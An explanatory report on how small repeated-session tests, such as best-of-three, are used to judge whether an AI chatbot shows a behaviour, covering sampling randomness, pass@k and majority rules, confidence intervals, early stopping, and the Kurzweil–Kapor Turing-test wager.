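# Best-of-three tests of AI behaviour: how a few repeated sessions are used to judge what a model has learned, and what they can show

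## How a few sessions are used to judge a model's behaviour

A best-of-three test is an informal way to settle a claim about what an AI system does. Someone gives the system the same request three times, each time in a new conversation, and decides the claim by a simple rule, most often "yes if it does the thing at least twice". People repeat the request because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can respond differently to identical words, so a single conversation is weak evidence. No standards body appears to have published a protocol called "best of three", but researchers, forecasters and people settling bets all use tests of this kind, some with three runs and some with five or ten.

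Suppose a company updates its chatbot, and Ana says the new version has learned to ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous. Her colleague Ben doubts it, so they agree to paste the same question into three new conversations: "How do I get to Cambridge from the airport?" The question doesn't specify the airport, or whether Cambridge is the one in England or Massachusetts. Twice the chatbot asks which Cambridge Ana means, and once it recommends the train from Stansted without asking. Ana thinks she has won, but that depends on what they agreed beforehand and on how the old version behaved, which neither of them checked.

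### Why the same words get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities and usually draws the next token at random according to them. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an invented example similar to Ana's case. A customer-support agent (a model that can take actions through software as well as write) has four possible next moves: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which convert to probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. So with the same customer and message, about one session in seven opens with a clarifying question.

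The *temperature* is a number $T$ by which the software divides every score before the conversion. If $z_i$ is the score of option $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores and a high one flattens them. In the support example, which used $T=1$, the chance of a clarifying question falls to 4.3% at $T=0.5$ and rises to 21.4% at $T=2$. Setting $T=0$ would mean dividing by zero, so software treats it as an instruction to take the top-scoring token every time. The agent then always looks up the order and never asks. Nothing about the model itself has changed across these cases, so "how often does it ask?" has no answer until someone states the temperature. (The example squeezes a whole action into one draw. A real clarifying question takes many tokens and can start in many ways. But the early draws matter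 a lot, because each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next: a reply that starts with "Which" is heading for a question.)

On ordinary servers, repeated sessions at temperature zero often differ, so a best-of-three test can still show variation at that setting. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Thinking Machines, reports an experiment in which the lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an openly available Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

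The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions. The number of people using the service at that moment can therefore change the scores slightly, which can change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied. When Thinking Machines replaced the relevant routines with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that evaluation setups and regression tests still commonly assume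 that the prompt and the settings fix the output.

When an agent's wording differs between runs, its behaviour often differs too, though it need not. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve setups ten times each on a benchmark of 500 real software bugs. Within a single setup, the share of bugs solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the worst run and the best, and setting the temperature to zero did not shrink the spread. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 99 programming problems to 16 models, five times each at a low temperature. About 80% of the time, a model either passed a problem in all five runs or failed it in all five. That suggests the variation occurs mostly in a minority of borderline tasks, at least for short programming problems at that temperature. Ana and Ben's three sessions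 are an attempt to find out whether the Cambridge question is borderline for their chatbot.

### Sessions, trials and the success rate

A *session* is one conversation with a model, or one run of it, with no memory of other sessions. Sessions that do influence each other cause separate problems, discussed later. A *trial* is a session that someone has scored as a success or failure on the behaviour being tested.

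Before they start, Ana and Ben need to choose one definition of asking for clarification. The chatbot might give directions to Cambridge in England and add "or did you mean Massachusetts?", which both answers and asks. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) put such a reply in both categories. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) count any explicit request to the user for relevant information or permission, but not an agent's checks on its own work. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a dedicated function for questioning the user and recorded each use of it, so they presumably didn't count questions typed into ordinary replies. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, offers a sensible test in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*: a task is clear enough if two experts, working independently, would reach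 the same pass-or-fail verdict. The guide also recommends testing cases where the behaviour should *not* occur. These cases matter because a chatbot that answered every message with "what do you mean?" would get a perfect score on the Cambridge question.

The *success rate*, written $p$, is the probability that the model shows the behaviour in one trial under stated conditions. These include the model version, the exact wording of the request, the temperature, the tools available and any hidden instructions the company adds. Nobody can observe $p$ directly, and Ana and Ben's two successes in three trials are compatible with a wide range of values.

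Gulati and colleagues ran three models, all older ones by now, through 100 sessions each on office tasks with a piece of information missing. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. These figures pool seven different tasks, so GPT-5.2 didn't necessarily have a roughly even chance of asking in every session. It may have asked nearly always on some tasks and almost never on others. Huang and colleagues make the same point about success rates. An agent that succeeds once in three runs on every task has the same average as one that succeeds in all three runs on a third of the tasks and never on the rest. The difference matters a great deal to someone who relies on the agent for one particular task.

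### Can, usually does, always does, has learned

Ana said that the chatbot "has learned to ask". People slide easily between that and three other claims, and each needs different evidence.

The easiest claim to establish is that the model *can* ask, because one genuine success shows it, however many times the model fails. Failures are much weaker evidence that it can't. Anthropic says that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task itself is usually broken.

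Here, a model *usually* asks for clarification if it does so more than half the time. A model may be able to ask and still do so far less often. Su and Cardie gave ten models questions from a set in which human annotators had marked the ambiguous ones. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models flagged roughly 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given the same questions to answer, they asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. The flagging rates somewhat overstate the models' ability to recognise ambiguity, because many also called a lot of clear questions ambiguous. None of the ten is newer than GPT-4.1, but the tendency not to ask hasn't obviously gone away. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, asked fewer questions on average than its ambiguous programming tasks required.

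A single counterexample disproves the claim that the model *always* asks, and Ana and Ben already have one in the Stansted reply. If all three sessions had gone Ana's way, they would have been consistent with the claim but far from proving it.

The claim that the chatbot *has learned* to ask is a claim about a change, so it needs a comparison with the old version, given the same request, settings and scoring. Two out of three would suggest a change if the old version asked in one session in twenty, but not if it already asked in about half, because Ana would then have seen roughly the same result without any update. Even a real rise may come from something other than learning. In the software-bug experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, changing the temperature setting from zero to 1 raised the share of bugs one model solved from 20.4% to 31.4%. A new hidden instruction ("ask if unsure") could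 have a similar effect on Ana's chatbot. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) also warns that companies can replace the model behind a product without announcing it or changing the product's name. Ana can therefore make the comparison only if she kept records of earlier sessions or the company still offers the old version under its own label.

### What "best of three" means depends on who hears it

A *resolution rule* is a rule, fixed in advance, for turning the trial results into one verdict. Fixing it in advance matters because most results can be used to support either side once everyone has seen them. "Best of three" can refer to more than one such rule.

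In sport, the first side to win two games wins a best-of-three match. The equivalent for a chatbot is the *majority-of-three rule*, which gives a verdict of yes if at least two of the three trials succeed. In machine learning, "best of n" instead means that the software generates n outputs and keeps the best. One good output is enough, provided that whoever does the picking can recognise it. That amounts to the *at-least-once rule*, which researchers write as pass@k and which gives a yes if any of k trials succeeds. The stricter *every-time rule*, written pass^k, gives a yes only if all k trials succeed. With three trials, the rules give the following verdicts.

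| Successes in three trials | At least once | Majority of three | Every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | no |
| 1 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes |

The chatbot asked in two of Ana's three sessions, so it passes a best-of-three test in both the tennis sense, which requires a majority, and the machine-learning sense, which requires at least one success. If it had asked in only one session, it would have passed only in the machine-learning sense.

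The rules correspond roughly to different claims. Passing at least once fits "can", passing a majority of the time fits "usually", and passing every time fits "always". None of them can show that a model "has learned" something, because all three use only sessions with the new version. Anthropic recommends the at-least-once measure for tools where one success is enough, and the every-time measure for agents that must be consistent, such as those that deal with customers. The choice of rule can greatly change the result. One setup tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of the software bugs on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time.

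### Who settles for so few sessions

Many researchers judge a model's behaviour from a few sessions, and many use fewer than three. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, most papers on agents are based on one run of each task. Gulati and colleagues used three trials per condition and the at-least-once rule in their main experiment, which measured when a clarification helps most.

The obvious reason for running each test only a few times is the amount of computation required. Huang and colleagues tested 48 tasks in seven versions each, on twenty combinations of a model with the software that operates it. Three runs of each of these 6,720 settings came to 20,160 runs, and ten of each would have come to 67,200. The 60,000 agent runs in the software-bug experiment consumed 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 per run. More repetition may also add little precision. Zhou and colleagues calculate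 that on their programming benchmark even unlimited repeats would narrow the margin of error on a typical model's score by only about 14%, because most of the uncertainty comes from which problems the benchmark happens to contain. They recommend a pilot of two or three runs to measure how much the results vary, then using the rest of the budget for new problems.

People in Ana and Ben's position have other reasons to use three sessions. Three sessions take a few minutes, a majority of three can't end in a tie, and the format is familiar from sport. If they ran a hundred, they would have to agree on what percentage counts as "asks clarifying questions", which might well be harder to settle than the original dispute. Both can accept a short test with a familiar rule before they know who it will favour.

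The researchers' argument for small numbers of runs doesn't apply to Ana and Ben, though. A benchmark with three runs per task averages over dozens or hundreds of tasks, so good luck on one tends to offset bad luck on another. Ana and Ben have three sessions of a single request, so they have no other tasks to average over.

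## The majority-of-three rule worked through

Ana and Ben's chatbot asked which Cambridge she meant in two sessions out of three, so it passed under the majority-of-three rule. To judge how much that pass shows, it helps to first calculate how often an imaginary chatbot with a known success rate would pass, and then reason backwards from the actual result.

### From a success rate to a verdict

Suppose the chatbot asks with the same probability $p$ in every session, and no session influences another. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) make the same assumptions in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, so repeating a task can change the outcome but not the probability of each outcome.

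Three sessions can go eight ways. One of the eight is three successes, which has probability $p^3$. Three of them contain exactly two successes, because the single failure can come first, second or third, and each of these has probability $p^2(1-p)$. The remaining four contain one success or none. The chance of a yes is therefore

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

A *pass curve* is the graph of this chance against $p$. The other two rules have simpler curves. The at-least-once rule gives a no only if all three sessions fail, so its curve is $1-(1-p)^3$. The every-time rule needs three successes, so its curve is $p^3$. (Benchmarks often estimate these last two from more than three runs of each task, which takes a different formula.)

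| Success rate $p$ | At least once | Majority of three | Every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 65.7% | 21.6% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| 0.7 | 97.3% | 78.4% | 34.3% |
| 0.8 | 99.2% | 89.6% | 51.2% |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 97.2% | 72.9% |

The row for 0.3 shows how much a misunderstanding about "best of three" can matter. A chatbot that asks in 30% of sessions probably fails if Ana and Ben mean a majority and probably passes if they mean at least once. Ana's chance of winning is three times as high under the second meaning, even though the chatbot's behaviour is the same.

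Now compare the majority column with $p$ itself, which is the chance of a yes from a single session. At 0.3 the majority rule lowers that chance to 21.6%, and at 0.7 it raises it to 78.4%. At 0.5 it makes no difference. The reason is easiest to see by imagining that Ana and Ben run one session, note the answer, and then run two more. The extra sessions change the verdict only if both of them disagree with the first. A failure followed by two successes has probability $p^2(1-p)$ and turns a no into a yes. A success followed by two failures has probability $p(1-p)^2$ and turns a yes into a no. The net effect on the chance of a yes is

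$$p^2(1-p) - p(1-p)^2 = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive when $p$ is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. The biggest shift is 9.6 percentage points, at success rates of about 0.21 and 0.79.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a general version of this argument about juries in 1785. Suppose a jury has an odd number of members, to avoid ties, and each juror votes independently with the same probability of being correct. If that probability is above one half, the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 as the jury grows. If it is below one half, a larger jury does worse, so a single juror is best. The same calculation applies to repeated sessions. If each session has a probability $p=0.6$ of a yes, the chance of a majority yes rises only from 60% with one session to 64.8% with three. It is 68.3% with five, 75.3% with eleven and about 98% with 101.

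The theorem doesn't carry over fully, because jurors vote on a fact that exists apart from their votes, such as whether the defendant did it, while Ana and Ben's sessions are instances of the behaviour in dispute. A majority over many sessions shows only whether $p$ is above one half, which is the right test if Ana claims that the chatbot *usually* asks. Suppose she had claimed instead that it asks at least a third of the time. A chatbot with $p=0.4$ would make her claim true, but it would fail a majority of three 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time, so running more sessions would make the rule more likely to reject her true claim.

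### From a result back to the success rate

Ana and Ben don't know $p$. They saw two successes and one failure, and they want to know which success rates could plausibly have produced that result.

A *confidence interval* is a range of success rates calculated from the results by a method that captures the true rate in a stated share of uses, usually 95%. The Clopper–Pearson method, often called "exact", uses the probabilities above directly and captures the true rate at least as often as stated. For two successes in three, the lower limit is the success rate at which two or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The pass curve gives this probability, so $3p^2-2p^3=0.025$ and $p=0.094$. The upper limit is the rate at which two or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, so $1-p^3=0.025$ and $p=0.992$.

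The interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.99, so it includes chatbots that ask in anywhere from 10% to 98% of sessions. If the chatbot had asked in all three of Ana's sessions, the lower limit would have come from $p^3=0.025$, giving an interval from about 0.29 to 1, which still wouldn't rule out a chatbot that asks less than half the time.

A more familiar method takes the observed proportion plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It rests on the central limit theorem, which says roughly that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve, but three results are too few to rely on this. For two out of three, the method gives an interval of 0.13 to 1.20, although no probability can exceed 1. For three out of three, it gives an interval of zero width at exactly 1, as if it were certain that the chatbot always asks. Milletarì and Kundu warn that a run of nothing but successes makes the estimated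 error zero but doesn't establish that the true rate is 1.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known success rates, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. Even at 100 questions, the familiar intervals labelled 95% contained it only 92.5% of the time. At three, the failure is simple enough to work out by hand. If all success rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely, half of all three-session tests end in three successes or three failures. In each of those the interval shrinks to a point and misses, so a "95%" interval contains the true rate less than half the time.

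Bowyer and colleagues also think the exact interval is wider than it needs to be. They recommend either the Wilson interval, which is a corrected version of the familiar one, or a Bayesian interval, which starts from a stated assumption about $p$ (a *prior*) and updates it on the results. The table gives all three intervals for Ana's result and for a clean sweep.

| Method (95%) | Two of three | Three of three |
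|---|---|---|
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.09 to 0.99 | 0.29 to 1 |
| Wilson | 0.21 to 0.94 | 0.44 to 1 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.19 to 0.93 | 0.40 to 0.99 |

The choice of method moves the limits by about a tenth, which is too little to fix the test. Under all three methods, a result of two out of three is compatible with both a chatbot that rarely asks and one that nearly always does.

The Bayesian approach can also give the probability that $p$ exceeds one half, which is what Ana wants to know. A *uniform prior* treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the test. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the plausibility of each rate is proportional to $p^s(1-p)^f$, and the share of the total lying above 0.5 is the probability that the chatbot usually asks. This probability is 11/16, or 69%, after two successes and one failure, and 15/16, or 94%, after three successes.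 It is 75% after a single success, so by this measure Ana had a better case then than she has now, with two successes and a failure.

Under the same prior, the average of the updated distribution is $(s+1)/(n+2)$, where $n$ is the number of sessions. The chatbot's estimated success rate is therefore 0.6 after two successes in three sessions and 0.8 after three in three, both closer to 0.5 than the raw proportions. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes estimates of this kind for ranking models. When every model has the same number of trials, these estimates rank the models in the same order as plain averages, but their margins of error reflect the uncertainty more accurately.

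The uniform prior could be called arbitrary, and the repeated runs of Zhou and colleagues suggest that many tasks have rates near 0 or 1. The Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that gives extra weight to both ends, changes the two figures only to 71% and 97%. But it is still symmetrical, so it doesn't represent Ben's scepticism. He thinks the chatbot probably *doesn't* ask, and he may have decent reasons, such as months of using it.

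### Why the count should be published

A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Ana and Ben can agree on this ratio even if they disagreed about how likely each hypothesis was beforehand. Suppose Ana's claim is that $p=0.8$ and Ben's is that $p=0.2$. The probability of exactly two successes is $3\times0.8^2\times0.2=0.384$ if Ana is right and $3\times0.2^2\times0.8=0.096$ if Ben is right, so the result favours Ana by a factor of 4. Three successes would have had probabilities of 0.512 and 0.008, favouring Ana by a factor of 64.

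If Ana tells a colleague only that the chatbot passed a best-of-three test, the colleague has to use the pass curve, which gives a 0.896 chance of passing for a rate of 0.8 and 0.104 for a rate of 0.2. A pass is therefore about 8.6 times as likely at the higher rate. That ratio overstates the evidence from two out of three by a factor of about two, and understates the evidence from three out of three by a factor of more than seven.

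For this pair of hypotheses, each success multiplies the ratio by $0.8/0.2=4$, and each failure divides it by 4. One success and one failure cancel, so two successes in three sessions change the ratio exactly as much as one success in one session. On balance, the second and third sessions gave Ana and Ben no further evidence about which of them was right.

Each of them turns the ratio into a belief by multiplying it by their own starting odds. If Ben gave Ana's hypothesis a 10% chance before the test, his odds were 1 to 9. Two out of three should raise his 10% to 31%, and three out of three would have raised it to 88%. If he heard only "majority yes", he would reach 49%, which is too high for two out of three and too low for three out of three.

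Reporting only a majority "yes" instead of "2 of 3" can even reverse the direction of the evidence. A majority yes is about twice as probable if the chatbot asks 95% of the time as it is if the chatbot asks half the time, so the verdict alone supports the higher rate. But *exactly* two out of three has a probability of 13.5% at the higher rate and 37.5% at the lower, so the count supports the lower rate by nearly three to one.

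### Whether the chatbot has learned

The calculations so far cover only the new version. Ana originally claimed that the chatbot *has learned* to ask, and a natural test is to run the majority-of-three rule on both versions. If the old version fails and the new one passes, Ana and Ben count that as learning.

Suppose the update did nothing and both versions ask half the time. Each version then has a 50% chance of passing, so the old version fails and the new one passes in 25% of comparisons. In those cases, a tester would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had learned to ask. In another 25%, the tester would wrongly conclude that it had forgotten. Testing only the new version would mislead more often, since it would pass half the time. People who look for changes also usually check several behaviours, which makes a false finding more likely. Someone who checks ten unrelated habits, each with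 an unchanged rate of one half, has a 94% chance of finding at least one that the model has apparently learned.

The test misses real changes too. If the update raised the success rate from 0.3 to 0.7, the old version fails with probability 78.4% and the new one passes with probability 78.4%, so the old version fails and the new one passes in only 61% of comparisons. Both versions pass in another 17%, and both fail in another 17%. In the remaining 5% or so, the old version passes and the new one fails, so the chatbot seems to have got worse. The pattern Ana hopes for is therefore only about two and a half times as likely after this large improvement as when both versions have a success rate of one half.

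Here again, the counts give more information than the verdicts. More than half of the false alarms at $p=0.5$ come from the smallest possible change, from one success in three to two. That result is only 1.4 times as likely under the real rise as when nothing has changed, so it is very weak evidence of a rise. A jump from none to three is 7.5 times as likely under the real rise, which makes it useful evidence, but it happens in only 12% of comparisons even when the rise is real.

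One can check these results without assuming any success rates. If three of the six sessions were successes and three sessions are drawn at random to be the "new version", the draw contains all three successes one time in 20. So even the most extreme outcome Ana could get, none of three before and three of three after, would come up by luck in 5% of draws. One success before and two after is much weaker evidence, because a random draw contains at least two of the three successes half the time.

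The comparison works far better for a behaviour that the old version almost never showed. Suppose the rate rises from 0.05 to 0.8. The old version then fails and the new one passes in 89% of comparisons, against 0.7% if the rate had stayed at 0.05. A best-of-three comparison can detect a change that large, but it mostly can't distinguish gradual shifts from luck, and gradual shifts are presumably common when a company adjusts a product.

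### Stopping at 2–0

If the first two sessions both succeed, the third cannot change the majority result, so Ana and Ben may reasonably wonder why they should run it.

If the first two sessions agree, the third can't change the verdict, so it needn't be run. *Multiple Category-Lot Quality Assurance Sampling* describes a similar shortcut in a public-health survey design with 15 observations and a threshold of seven. A surveyor whose first eight observations are all successes can stop, because the classification is already settled. Stopping early doesn't change the error rates or the pass curve (which statisticians call the operating characteristic curve). The saving is modest with three sessions, since the average number needed is $2+2p(1-p)$, which is 2.5 at $p=0.5$ and about 2.1 at $p=0.95$.

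Stopping early can bias the estimated success rate. Suppose Ana stops a test whenever she is 2–0 up, Ben insists on finishing all the others, and the true rate is 0.5. A quarter of their tests stop early, each with a recorded rate of 100%, and the rest average 39%. The average across all tests is 54%, although the chatbot asks only half the time. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* describes the same pattern in medical trials that can end after a first stage, where the estimated benefit of a treatment tends to be too high if the trial stops there and too low if it continues. According to *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I*, the statistician Cox recognised in 1952 that the option to stop early biases the usual estimate.

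Stopping at 0–2 as well makes the procedure fairer but doesn't remove the bias. *Generalizing boundaries for triangular designs, and efficacy estimation at extended follow-ups* notes that the observed success rate tends to be too high in trials that stop early for success, and too low in those that stop early because the treatment seems ineffective. In Ana and Ben's test, the only rate between 0 and 1 at which the two errors cancel is $p=0.5$. A chatbot with a true rate of 80% would average 83.2% over many tests, and one with a true rate of 20% would average 16.8%. For a true rate $p$, the bias is $p(1-p)(2p-1)/3$, a third of the shift that the majority rule produces.

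An unbiased estimate does exist. It is 100% after 2–0, 0% after 0–2, and 50% after 2–1 or 1–2, so it ignores the third session whenever there is one. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* discusses the general drawback that some corrections remove bias by discarding information, as this one does. If anyone plans to use the rate, running the third session every time is simpler.

If Ana and Ben stop after two sessions, they should report "2–0, stopped" and not "three out of three" or "100%". Two successes in two sessions are 16 times as likely at a success rate of 0.8 as at 0.2, compared with 64 times for three successes in three. The exact interval for the rate runs from about 0.16 to 1.

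### The case for three sessions

The majority-of-three rule seldom errs when $p$ is near 0 or 1, and most of the difficult cases above have success rates in the middle. A chatbot that asks in only 5% of sessions would pass a single-session test 5% of the time, but it passes a majority of three only 0.7% of the time because it has to ask in at least two sessions. By symmetry, a chatbot that asks in 95% of sessions fails only 0.7% of the time. Each of the other two rules protects against only one of these mistakes. At a rate of 0.05, the at-least-once rule gives a false pass 14% of the time, and at 0.95 the every-time rule gives a false failure just as often.

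The majority-of-three rule protects against one fluke. Engineers use the same idea when they build three copies of a circuit into a satellite so that two working copies override a faulty one. This works because faults are rare, and it would not help if each copy were wrong half the time.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) gives some evidence of how consistent real behaviour is, using AI judges, which are models that choose the better of two answers. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair went against its most common verdict. Yagubyan then drew smaller samples from the 50 runs to see how often they gave the same verdict as the full set. A single run matched it 86.6% of the time, and a majority of three about 90%. Reaching 95% took eleven runs.

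That gain is smaller than the pass curve might suggest. If every pair had the same 13.6% rate of dissenting verdicts, a majority of three would be wrong only about 5% of the time, not 10%. The difference probably arises because the average combines two groups of pairs. On 14 pairs the judges were nearly consistent, with 2.9% of verdicts dissenting, and three runs matched the full set 95% of the time. On the other 15 pairs, 23.6% of verdicts dissented, and it took 15 runs to match the full set even 90% of the time. Extra votes help little when the judges' verdicts are almost evenly split, and most of the errors occur on those pairs.

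The experiment is small, and both judges are old models from one company. Yagubyan also varied the order of the two answers between runs, and GPT-4o-mini tended to favour whichever came first, so some of the disagreement is probably due to order rather than chance. The division into steady and unsteady cases does match what Zhou and colleagues found for programming problems. If it holds generally, three sessions are enough for many questions, but the rest need far more.

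Ana and Ben couldn't have known in advance whether the Cambridge question was steady or borderline, but their split result makes it more likely to be borderline. Three sessions disagree with one another 75% of the time at a success rate of 0.5, compared with only 14% at 0.05 or 0.95. A majority of three is least reliable for borderline questions.

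## Two public wagers: a majority of three judges, and one good picture in ten

Ana and Ben are imaginary, but people have bet real money on rules like theirs. In 2002 Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, and Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet on whether a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Their test includes a vote among three judges. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander and a commenter called Vitor bet on whether image-generating programs would learn to draw a scene exactly as described. A program needed only one correct picture in ten for each scene.

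### Three judges, three humans and a computer

Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a computer should count as intelligent if people who interviewed it and a human by text couldn't reliably tell which was which. He left out many details, including how long the interviews should last and who should conduct them. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) fills in those details for a public bet. The winner chooses a charity to receive the stake, which is $20,000 according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (Press and Appearances, 2014).

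In one round of the test, three judges each hold four text interviews, one with the computer and one with each of three human competitors. Each interview lasts two hours, for a total of 24 hours. Each judge then labels every candidate as human or machine and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer passes only if at least two judges label it human and its median rank (the middle of its three ranks) equals or beats the median ranks of at least two of the humans.

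Kurzweil doesn't explain every choice, but most of them prevent an obvious problem with the test. Two hours gives a judge time to return to earlier answers and notice contradictions, which makes it hard for a program to rely on jokes and evasions. The judges must not know the human competitors, or they could recognise them. All the candidates may invent a life story, since a computer that had to tell the truth would reveal itself when asked about its childhood. The rules also exclude anyone whose intelligence a machine has enhanced, so a human competitor can't use a chatbot's answers. The majority rule keeps a single judge from deciding the bet by being gullible, which would help Kurzweil, or very suspicious, which would help Kapor.

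The ranking addresses a weakness in the vote by making each judge compare the computer with real people. In the vote, judges label each candidate separately, so an indecisive judge might call all four human. The computer would then count as having fooled even a judge who found it the least convincing of the four.

The ranking condition is also surprisingly hard to meet, because even a computer that no judge can tell from a person would fail it in nearly half of all rounds. The judges would in effect be ranking the four candidates at random. In any round, at least two candidates have medians high enough to meet the condition, and ties sometimes allow a third or a fourth to qualify. If the judges rank independently, the average number who qualify is 2.25. The computer is equally likely to be any of the four candidates, so its chance of meeting the condition is 2.25/4, or about 56%.

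The number of rounds and the way they are combined therefore matter. Kurzweil's rules require at least three rounds at each testing event but don't specify how many the computer has to pass. (He calls a round a "trial" and an event a "session", but this report already uses those words in other senses.) A committee of three, with one member from each side and one neutral, is to write the detailed procedures. Suppose the vote gave the perfect imitator no trouble and only the ranking mattered. It would pass an event of three rounds 92% of the time if it needed one good round, 59% if it needed a majority, and 18% if it had to pass all three. The committee could in effect decide the bet by choosing among these rules.

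Kurzweil or a committee member can call for events before the final one in 2029, and Kurzweil wins the bet if a computer passes any of them. An at-least-once rule therefore applies across events, whatever rule applies within each one. A computer with a 10% chance of passing each event would have a 27% chance of passing at least one of three. Two provisions limit the number of events. Whoever calls an early event has to find the money for it, and the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, doesn't have to hold more than two before the last.

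### Judges who ask the same question

The pass curve for a majority of three assumes that the trials don't affect each other and that nothing else makes them succeed or fail together. Separate conversations with a chatbot can come close to this, but human judges may not, because people from similar backgrounds tend to ask similar things. According to an account on Gigamonkeys, Cynthia Clay was a human competitor in an early contest for the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test competition, and her subject was Shakespeare. Nearly all the judges asked her about her favourite play.

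In the extreme case, all three judges ask the same obvious question and vote entirely on the answer. If the computer has a 30% chance of having a convincing answer ready, it fools all three judges 30% of the time and none of them the rest of the time. If the judges' votes were independent and it had a 30% chance of fooling each one, it would win a majority only 21.6% of the time. Requiring a majority doesn't filter out a lucky answer when all the judges hear the same one.

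The shared question also makes a unanimous vote look like stronger evidence than it is. With independent judges, a 3–0 result is 64 times as likely at a success rate of 0.8 as at 0.2. With judges who always vote together, it is only 4 times as likely, the same as a single vote. Real judges would fall somewhere between these cases, and two hours of conversation should make their votes more independent, since they will run out of obvious questions. But all three judges compare the computer with the same three people. If one of those people writes stiffly, the computer gains a place in all three rankings.

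The committee could reduce the problem by choosing judges from different backgrounds and by replacing the judges and competitors between rounds. Adding more judges of the same kind would help much less.

### A rate from many conversations

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen measured how often models fooled people, rather than whether one model could fool a panel. They ran two experiments with separate groups of participants. Each interrogator held two simultaneous five-minute text conversations, one with another participant and one with a computer program, and then chose which one they thought was human. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time and Llama 3.1 56% of the time when the models were instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. They chose GPT-4o 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s,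 which they chose 23% of the time.

At those rates, each program would have had the following chance of passing a majority vote of three independent interrogators.

| Program | Picked as the human | Chance of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 59% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 11% |

So a single panel of three judges would fail GPT-4.5 nearly one time in five and pass ELIZA about one time in eight. If each program faced its own panel, ELIZA, which dates from the 1960s, would have a small chance of coming out ahead.

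These results don't show how GPT-4.5 would do under Kurzweil's rules. A program has far fewer chances to make a mistake in a five-minute conversation than in a two-hour one. Jones and Bergen's interrogators also had to pick one of two candidates, so a program indistinguishable from a person would score 50%, whereas a judge in the wager can label everyone human. The forced choice is closer to the wager's ranking condition than to its vote.

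Kurzweil did not claim victory in 2014, when people credited a chatbot called Eugene Goostman with passing a Turing test. According to *Press and Appearances*, he found the chatbot lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. The bet runs until the end of 2029. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus have put the chance of a pass at 85% in response to the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020).

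### Five scenes, ten pictures each

The second wager came from an argument about DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022. It could draw astronauts, foxes and lipstick, but when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers call the skill it lacked *compositionality*, the ability to combine parts in the relations that a description specifies. Alexander expected ordinary progress to fix the problem soon. Vitor thought it showed that such systems had no internal model of the world, and that solving it properly would be about as hard as building a general artificial intelligence.

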